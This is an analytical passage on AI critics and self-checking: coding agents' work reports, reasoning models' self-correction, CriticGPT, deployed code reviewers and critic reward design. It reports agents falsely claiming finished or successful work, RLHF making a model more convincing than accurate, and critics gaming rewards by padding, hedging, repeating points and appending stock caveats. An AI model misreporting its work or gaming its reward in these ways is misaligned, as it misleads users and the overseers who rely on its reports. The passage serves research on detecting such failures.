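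The agents were much more open about defects in other people's work. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and the agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it. The remaining 17% resemble the flaws that Saunders and colleagues were looking for, since the agent had read the evidence but didn't report the defect. The experiment can't show whether the agents missed those defects or recognised them and left them out.

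The difference between 83.2% and 19.6% isn't a fair measure of bias, because finding defects was the agents' task and admitting a gap meant conceding that they hadn't finished it. Smyth and colleagues also made the file sets demanding, since simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. The false claims still mattered, because agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

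Reports from ordinary work have similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69.3% overstated the success of the work.

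In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after that, and discovered that its repair had skipped every instruction it was meant to run. It had claimed a result it hadn't checked, rather than hiding a defect it knew about. The 37.24% figure includes claims of this kind, so it doesn't measure how often agents conceal what they know.

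A separate reviewer with access to the agent's records can catch many of these false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 of the reports and the records of the preceding work. With a guide to common types of false claim, the model achieved an F1 of 93.06%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. Its score was about 13 points lower when they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

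## Self-checking that leaves the answer unchanged

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often with phrases such as "wait, let me check". A model can write such a phrase and then repeat the same calculation, even though the phrase looks like self-criticism. Readers can test the phrase by checking whether the answer changed afterward and whether the change improved it.

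Researchers doubted such checks before reasoning models became common. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It also raised the question of why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. One possible explanation is that checking can be easier than solving, as when someone substitutes a solution back into an equation.

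### Four possible outcomes

The first answer can be right or wrong, and so can the revised one, so there are four possible transitions:

- **Right to right.** The model keeps a right answer.
- **Wrong to wrong.** It keeps a mistake or replaces it with another.
- **Wrong to right.** It repairs a mistake.
- **Right to wrong.** It spoils a right answer.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, check their answers and revise them:

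| First answer to revised answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 69 | 58 |
| Wrong to wrong | 26 | 15 |
| Wrong to right | 4 | 15 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 12 |
| Accuracy before and after | 70%, 73% | 70%, 73% |

Both models gain three percentage points, but 5 of Model A's answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, compared with 27 of Model B's. Model B is more useful to someone who can test answers, for example by running a program, because at least one of its first and revised answers was right for 85 questions, compared with 74 for Model A. A user who sees only the revised answers doesn't get this benefit, and 12 of Model B's wrong revised answers are to questions it first answered correctly.

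### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measure these two abilities separately. The confidence level is the share of right answers that a model keeps, and the critique score is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Together they determine the accuracy after revision:

new accuracy = old accuracy × confidence level + (1 − old accuracy) × critique score

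Model A has a confidence level of 98.6% (69 of 70) and a critique score of 13.3% (4 of 30). Model B has a confidence level of 82.9% and a critique score of 50%. If 90% of the first answers had been right and these rates stayed the same, Model A's accuracy would remain at about 90%, but Model B's would fall to about 80%. Changing answers freely does more harm when more of the first answers are right.

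Yang and colleagues tested eleven models available in 2024 by asking each question a second time. These are some of the results on school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% |
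| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama did, but it had so few wrong answers to repair that its accuracy fell. To compare models that start from different accuracies, Yang and colleagues also calculate a relative score:

relative score = (new accuracy − old accuracy²) / (2 × old accuracy − 2 × old accuracy²)

A score of 0.5 means that accuracy didn't change. A model would score 1 if it kept every right answer and fixed wrong ones as often as it normally answers a question correctly. Llama scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.37.

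A prompt can change how a model trades off critique against confidence. Telling Llama3-8B to look for errors raised its critique score from 29.3% to 48.7%, averaged over three tests, but lowered its confidence level from 90.9% to 67.8%.

On the yes-or-no questions among these tests, Llama changed 45.4% of its right answers and 62.3% of its wrong ones after that instruction. A model that changed answers at random would change both at the same rate, so only the difference of 16.9 percentage points reflects any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers just repeated the question, the rates were 14.0% and 29.8%, a difference of 15.8 points. The instruction made Llama change its answers much more often but hardly improved its ability to tell which ones were wrong.

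Newer training methods can make models revise more carefully. The model in *REIN* (2026), trained to reflect and to withhold doubtful answers, corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%).

### What happens after the first answer

Nobody has to ask a reasoning model to check its work, because it often continues after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections. The analysis had three steps:

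1. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the reasoning line by line and marked every line that gave a possible final answer. It didn't have to solve the problem, only to recognise what the question asked for.
2. A program checked whether each of these candidate answers was right.
3. The researchers treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection, and compared the two answers.

People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

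More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the reasoning but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% makes the reflections look less useful than they were, because most of them followed a correct answer and had nothing to repair. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% for its first candidates to 84.7% for its final answers. Only 18.8% of the first candidates were wrong, so the model must have repaired nearly a fifth of those wrong answers. For DeepSeek-R1, which went from 89.1% to 90.6%, the same calculation gives about one in seven. Some of these apparent repairs may be extraction errors.

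Six of the eight models produced more candidate answers per problem on the easiest collection than on either of the two hardest, where checking was most needed. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidates on the easy problems and about 4 on the hard ones. This fits the evidence from Boppana and colleagues that models often settle on the answer to an easy problem long before their text shows it.

A change of method is not necessarily a better sign of real reconsideration than a repeated calculation. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million pieces of reasoning from small Qwen and Llama models. The models changed method in about 6.3% of them, and accuracy was usually lower in those cases. But when the researchers prompted models to reconsider answers they had been uncertain about, accuracy on one maths test rose by 8.4 percentage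 points.

That is consistent with Boppana and colleagues' finding that backtracking tends to accompany real uncertainty, because a model can be uncertain and still choose no better an answer the second time.

### Trying again at an open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on producing trick questions for a psychological test. Unlike a maths problem with one right answer, this task has many acceptable answers but strict rules.

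In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The models' questions had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and they couldn't copy questions already in the test.

Three model judges evaluated the questions. For each one that failed, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself, and try again with that advice. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but little of that gain seems to come from reflection. Of the 77% of questions that failed at first, about 27% passed on the retry (21 percentage points of the total), which is little better than the 23% success rate of the first attempts.

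Of the 567 retries that failed, 484 (85%) repeated the original type of failure. A few types were so common that about 75% would have matched by chance, but models that had understood what went wrong should have repeated the same type less often than chance. Asking for a replacement without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Explaining the failure worked best on average, but the advantage wasn't significant for six of the eight models.

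In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number and wrote that it wasn't part of the test, although it was. After reflecting, the model gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle. It mentioned the rule against copying, but the rule had no effect on its choice.

The judges agreed only moderately with people (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact rates are uncertain. The task is also unusual, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

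### Finding the cause of an error

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 types. Four of these are forms of reflection: checking for errors, explaining why something went wrong, considering what would have happened otherwise, and adjusting the strategy. Nearly all the reflection they found was simple checking.

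In a rare exception, DeepSeek-R1 noticed while solving a geometry problem that part of a triangle was supposed to have an area of 288, although it had calculated an area of 81 for the whole triangle. It then worked out that its coordinates were only for drawing the diagram and started again without them. Identifying the cause mattered because a model that only noticed the contradiction could have restarted with the same coordinates.

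Chen and colleagues also examined the checks that models make after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections fixed formatting mistakes. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues may have found more corrections because they started from the first candidate answer in the reasoning, which could come well before the model finished its solution.

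In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer, then gave the model instructions and examples for explaining errors, considering alternatives and changing strategy. With this help, the model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

This suggests that many of the failures weren't due to a lack of ability. But all 62 answers were wrong, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would make wrong. Any second attempt might also have corrected some of the 43. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) compared reflection with a restart, intervening whenever a model's confidence dropped partway through a solution. Reflection led to a right answer in 65.8% of those cases, compared with 35.4% for a restart, so reflection can help more than just trying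 again.

### Corrections that never appear in the text

A model might correct an error without writing about it, just as it might write "let me check" without checking anything. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In one example, the error made the reasoning conclude $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18 without mentioning a mistake.

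For the three DeepSeek-R1 models, this happened on 55% to 78% of the school maths problems, and they corrected the error openly on fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did so on 42.7%. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had also found both open and silent corrections of inserted errors, even in models not specially trained in long reasoning.

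Phan and colleagues tried new problems, in case the models had remembered the answers. In another test, they hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, in case the models had ignored that reasoning and solved the problem again. The silent corrections continued in both tests.

Models recovered much less often from their own errors than from inserted ones. When their own reasoning on a school maths problem went wrong, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. Success on an inserted slip is therefore weak evidence that a model will catch its own misunderstandings, as with the blind spot that Tsui measured.

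Phan and colleagues then looked for the internal activity behind the silent corrections. They averaged each model's activity while it wrote correct final answers after faulty reasoning, and subtracted the average for correct answers after sound reasoning. They call the difference the critique vector. When they translated this vector into the words it made more likely, "Wait", "Nope" and "however" ranked highly.

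Adding this vector to a model's activity made it better at finding errors in written solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one test, and subtracting it made the model worse. Part of the effect may be a greater tendency to reject any solution, since Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct ones, but its combined score still improved. The gains on ordinary problems were small. On a 30-problem contest, the largest model solved 20 instead of 19.

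### When a confirming check is useful

A check that leaves a right answer unchanged has done what it should. Removing self-checks can lower accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its reasoning became 29.9% shorter, but its accuracy dropped from 84.7% to 80.9%.

Reflections can also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on six candidates made the models about 4 percentage points more accurate than training on one, even though it covered only half as many problems. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers. Including more examples of successful repairs didn't make the models better at repairing their own mistakes. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions helped by showing several approaches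 to the same problem.

Self-revision may be more useful when a model can add to its work without replacing an answer. In Pereira and colleagues' code-review test, a second pass helped all four models, and 8 of the 12 improvements (one for each pairing of model and judge) were statistically significant.

A check that confirms an answer is informative only if it is less likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. A tester can find out whether it is by applying the removal test to the model's own checks, since the outcome of a real check depends on whether the error is present. The test should include natural errors as well as inserted ones, because many inserted errors are much easier for models to find.

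In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to single reasoning steps. They alter the numbers in the steps before a self-check but leave the check correct. A model that uses the check can still reach the right answer, but in some cases the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

Another method scores each step by altering its numbers and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. The score is the average of two measurements, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them altered. In Kimi-K2.6, more than 30% of the steps on a maths test had an average effect of at most half a percentage point. Most of these steps were calculations, so the 30% figure isn't the share of self-checks that were empty. The measurement with altered earlier steps matters most for judging a self-check, because even a real check has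 nothing to correct when the earlier work is sound.

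## Training critics on human ratings of their critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques that people had written. Developers can also train a critic on people's ratings of its critiques, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method also used to train chatbots. People can't rate every critique produced during training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the critic to write critiques that get high predicted ratings.

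The critic learns to write whatever kind of critique the raters like. If the raters can't tell whether a critique found the real error, they have to judge it by something else.

### What people reward when they don't know the errors

A hurried rater who hasn't noticed the extra teaching in the tutoring study could easily prefer the buried review of the three. It lists ten points, most of them obviously true. The direct review makes one harsh accusation, which takes effort to check.

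The NeurIPS experiment with padded reviews shows how strong the preference for length can be. Goldberg and colleagues found that padding raised even the ratings for how well the reviewer had supported the criticisms, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, although it added no evidence. They also compared 418 pairs of ratings that authors gave to reviews of their own papers. In each pair, one review recommended acceptance and the other rejection, but the two were similar in length and outsiders had rated them about equally. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. A critic trained on ratings from the people it criticises could therefore learn to be lenient.

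Ratings do contain some information about substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which reviewers assessed a fictitious medical paper with planted flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of those flaws the reviewers had reported. The preference for length may also matter little when reviews differ only slightly in length. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers at the ICML conference to a policy that allowed limited help from language models. These reviewers wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer than those written under a ban, and the people overseeing the reviewers rated them only 0.08 points higher on a five-point range. Length explained part of that difference. But a model in training can lengthen its critiques by far more than 7% if doing so keeps increasing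 its reward.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this kind of training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it.

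However, the training had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR conference blog. The reward model never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only their beginnings, which didn't contain enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. When they repeated one version with a newer model and gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the trained model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

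The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates what happens when a judge has no access to the facts. A reward model that isn't given the story can only reward arguments for sounding right. People rating critiques of code they don't fully understand are in a similar position.

### Giving the raters an answer key

CriticGPT was OpenAI's main attempt to solve this problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it from a GPT-4 model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI hired contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in most of the code.

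The contractors first planted bugs, which the researchers call tampering:

1. A contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written and edited the code to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.
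4. They compared three critiques by models with a fourth made from their own description of the bug.

The rule in the third step removes easy bugs but keeps many that a critic can find. If a critic finds a bug with probability q on each try, the chance of at least one miss in three tries is 1 − q³. A bug that the critic finds half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing the rule, and one that it finds 90% of the time has a 27% chance. The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also gave the contractors a newer critic twice during the project to keep the bugs difficult.

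In the fourth step, the contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick or invented problem, and how concise it was. Finally, they rated how good it was overall compared with the others, and explained their ratings.

With these questions, a rater can credit a long critique for completeness and still mark it down for padding. The planted bug also gives the rater something specific to look for. A contractor who had added the extra teaching to the tutoring study would see immediately that the generic review had missed it. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on its other qualities, and they agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug.

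The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating, so the critic got no direct reward for finding the planted bug. The answer key could influence training only by changing which critiques the contractors preferred. They were told to prefer critiques that were accurate, complete and concise, but style could still sway them. They also tended to rate critiques that were based on their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did.

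### Trading completeness against false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that, after training, critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented problems. They used a search procedure to control this trade-off.

A program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, and the critic writes four alternative comments on what is wrong. The reward model selects the best two. The program then makes the critic quote another passage after each of these and write four alternative continuations. After four rounds, there are 28 critiques of different lengths (4 + 8 + 8 + 8). The program chooses the one with the highest value of

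reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

where m is a bonus for each additional passage. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If m is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If m is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore make the same critic more thorough or more careful without training it again. The standard setting produced an average of four comments. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people using the critiques to rate ChatGPT's answers.

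A critic that has to quote a passage must also criticise it, even if the code is correct. The reward model can reject a bad criticism only if it classifies that criticism as bad.

### What CriticGPT found

The researchers tested the critic on planted and natural bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem, and they were less severe and easier for people to find than the planted ones.

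Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique compared them. These are the results for natural bugs, with ties counted as half a win:

| Comparison | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

McAleese and colleagues give 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. A 95% interval for the first result would run from about 58% to 67%, so the preference for CriticGPT is clear. But we can't tell from the table whether CriticGPT did better alone or with a person. On planted bugs, the contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

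CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the specialised software that the code used, and some of the bugs were very hard. The researchers say that better human reviewers surely exist, so the result concerns the people OpenAI was paying for this work.

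The reward made substantive criticism more common but did not eliminate the performative kind. CriticGPT's critiques still contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than human ones, although fewer than ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT made the substantive criticism that someone could exploit this security flaw with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2". But it also made a performative one, warning that opening files in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", when the user had only asked for a function that opens a file.

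### People working with a critic

The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They were more complete than critiques by people working alone but not more complete than CriticGPT's, which makes sense if the contractors mainly removed bad comments.

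A rater may also accept a bad comment because it looks convincing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this risk in a related task, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were true. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People voting on each sentence without AI help were right 80.6% of the time, but did better than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about. When people checked only those sentences and saw the evidence the AI had found, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

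Help can therefore make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the helper's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people, in which people corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of help tested, even when their overall accuracy rose. For critiques, this suggests showing the rater evidence for a flaw, such as an input that makes the program fail, before giving a verdict on the whole work.

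### Answers that raters had called flawless

OpenAI also tried the critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most weren't about code, so they tested whether the critic's training carried over to unfamiliar kinds of work. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

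The critic must have found problems that the first raters had missed, unless the reviewers were deferring to it. But the difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much a critique helps a person, because the 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these probably contained more errors than the rest. A fairer test would give the same answers to two groups of reviewers, one with critiques and one without, and have experts check the disputed problems.

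A test with known right answers was less encouraging. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them, a reminder that people can like a critique that doesn't help them choose correctly. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard, because collecting suitable pairs had taken ChatGPT many attempts, while the critic got only one attempt at each solution.

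### Did the planted bugs make the difference?

To test whether tampering was worth the effort, the researchers trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers think that raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for, so the reward model learned less from their ratings.

This is the most important comparison in the study because it directly tests the effect of the answer key, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4 did the scoring in place of people, and the researchers don't report the size of the difference. The difference could also have causes other than disagreement among raters. Most of the training data came from tampered code, so a critic trained without it may have had much less to learn from. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so a critic can't learn to find serious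 bugs from them. A cleaner experiment would give all the raters the same buggy programs but show only half of them the description of the bug.

Another comparison suggests that the training as a whole helped. The ordinary ChatGPT had received more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained a comparison model about as much as CriticGPT, but only on ordinary ChatGPT data. CriticGPT without the search procedure found more of the natural bugs than this model and made fewer spurious claims, so what it learned from planted bugs carried over at least in part to natural ones.

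Because CriticGPT was trained on an artificial mix of bugs, it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. Without the search procedure, its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

The code was also short, averaging 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) or less in the training data, and the critic never had to follow a bug through several files. The researchers didn't test whether critiques improve the models trained with them. That would require training one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own into the ratings.

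### Reviewers in daily use

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was examining every pull request in the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT influenced their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code. OpenAI trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models that also write code.

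Its developers put precision before detection, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug would save 60 minutes, checking a comment about it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the comment has a 50% chance of being correct, its expected value is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so it is worth making. At 30%, the value is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes. A comment on a typo that saves only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 10. The formula thus accounts for both false alarms and nitpicks, although a developer can only estimate its inputs.

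Trębacz and colleagues report that human evaluators found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from the trained reviewer than from GPT-5, which was given a standard prompt and only the changed code. The trained reviewer also had better access to the project, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of access. They don't describe the reward used in training, so we can't tell how much it relied on human ratings.

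They also warn against using the same reviewer to train models that write code. For training, they prefer a checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. A model trained to score well with the reviewer that people use might learn to write overly cautious code, or code in whatever style that reviewer rates highly.

Other companies have also had to discourage false alarms. Cognition, which makes coding agents, worked with Applied Compute to train a bug finder called SWE-check. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, first aimed for a score that weighted precision and detection equally, like F1. When colleagues tried the resulting model, it reported bugs in many harmless changes, so the developers switched to a score that favoured precision. If a change has no known bugs, the model earns full marks for staying silent and nothing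 if it reports a bug. A critic trained this way has an incentive to say that it found no problems, which a critic asked for a list of faults usually lacks.

The final model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs from the same source as its training data. On bugs collected separately from Cognition's own code, its F1 was still 0.29 lower. Like CriticGPT, it was better at the kinds of bugs it had trained on.

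### Counting what programmers do with a comment

Once an AI code reviewer is in use, its developers can watch how programmers respond instead of paying people to rate critiques. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments by OpenAI's reviewer, and more than 80% of their reactions to its comments were positive.

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has made this kind of measure its main target. It tracks its reviewer's resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that programmers had fixed by the time they merged the code, as judged by a language model. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan describes 40 experiments that raised this rate from 52% to over 70% between July 2025 and January 2026. The average number of bugs reported per review also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7, so the improvement didn't come from reporting only the most clear-cut bugs.

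Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. But a spokesperson told VentureBeat that a finding counts as incorrect only if an engineer actively closes the comment without fixing the problem, so findings that engineers ignore aren't counted as incorrect.

The same reviewer can score very differently under these definitions. Suppose programmers fix 60 of its 100 comments, close one without fixing it, and ignore the other 39. Its resolution rate is 60%, but only 1% of its comments count as incorrect. The true share of false alarms could be higher or lower than either figure suggests, since programmers sometimes ignore real bugs or make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer.

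Neither measure counts the bugs the reviewer missed. Both favour comments that are quick to understand and easy to act on, so a reviewer could improve its score by reporting a missing check on one line instead of a flaw in the program's design.

Cursor now uses programmers' responses to change the behaviour of its code reviewer, Bugbot, directly. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Bugbot turns negative reactions, written replies and human reviewers' comments into instructions for later reviews of the same project. If human reviewers point out a bug it missed, it can learn to look for similar ones. But if programmers dislike a correct warning because the problem would take a lot of work to fix, it can learn to stop giving that warning.

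## Training critics on whether they detect or repair errors

Developers can reward a critic based on whether its comment matches a known flaw, whether it judged the work correctly, or whether the work improved after the criticism. They can check these results instead of relying on people's reactions, but a critic can earn some of these rewards without finding an error.

### When it pays to add a comment

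Suppose a critic gains g points for each comment that gets credit and loses c points for each one that doesn't. If a comment has a probability p of getting credit, its expected value is

p × g − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when

p > c / (g + c)

If g is 1 and c is 1/3, the threshold is a 25% chance of credit. A critic maximises its reward by making a comment with a 30% chance and leaving out one with a 20% chance. Raising c to 1 moves the threshold to 50%. If c is 0, every comment with any chance of credit is worth making, so the critic should list everything it can think of.

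The formula depends on the probability that a comment gets credit. When the matching rule is loose, this differs from the probability that the comment is right. Suppose a critic identifies the extra teaching as a possible explanation for the tutoring study's result. A comment naming the extra teaching has a 40% chance of credit, while "Other factors may explain these results" has a 60% chance because it matches more of the flaws that the study might have.

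| Penalty for a comment without credit | Value of the specific comment | Value of the vague comment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Hedging scores higher in every row. Raising the penalty makes this worse, because at a penalty of 1 the critic scores best by dropping the specific comment and keeping the vague one. A penalty limits guessing, but only a strict matching rule removes the advantage of hedging.

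### Rewards for covering a person's points

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, encountered the problem of free comments while training models to compare two answers to the same question. The model wrote a critique of both answers and chose the better one. To set the reward for the critique, a second model compared it with one a person had written about the same answers.

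At first, the reward was recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The critics learned to write far too many points, and their reward rose, but they did worse on benchmarks.

In a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, recall had separated good critiques from bad ones with 93.9% accuracy. This was the highest accuracy of any method tried. But nobody had trained the writers of those critiques to raise their recall, and a measure that works well on ordinary critiques can fail once a critic has learned to exploit it.

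The researchers switched to F1, which also takes precision into account. If a critique makes n points, h of which match the person's k points, then

F1 = 2h / (n + k)

Adding a point to a critique raises its expected F1 if the point's chance of being a new match is more than half the current F1. For example, a critic that makes six points and matches two of the person's four has an F1 of 40%, so adding any point with more than a 20% chance of being a new match raises its expected score. F1 therefore sets a threshold for adding points, but the threshold is low for weak critics, which have the most to gain from guessing.

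Wang and colleagues made two further choices that loosened this threshold. They compared only the core points, so nitpicks didn't lower a critique's score. They also gave the same bonus for any F1 above 50%. If the person made two core points, a critique that matched both and added three wrong ones would have an F1 of 57% and still receive the full bonus.

After long training with F1, the critics exploited another loophole by making the same point over and over. Their responses became very long, and the reward for their critiques kept rising while their choices got worse. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for either episode, so we don't know how much the critics exploited these rewards.

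A stock addition at the end of a text can also win reward. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt its answers to the user, with a reward model that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The model learned to end its answers with a short notice that mentioned the user's traits, which raised the reward considerably but hardly improved the answers. Although the notice wasn't a criticism, a standard paragraph of caveats at the end of every review could work in the same way.

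The remedy was a reward model that had to write a critique before giving its scores, combined with training on answers revised in response to those critiques. The smaller model then beat GPT-4o in 64.1% of comparisons, up from 53.1% with the original reward. Because the two changes were made together, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the written critiques from that of the revisions.

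### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A simpler method rewards the model for choosing the better of two answers, without scoring the critique. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before the correct guess.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers one for its structure. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. The model would earn the full reward even though it missed those errors.

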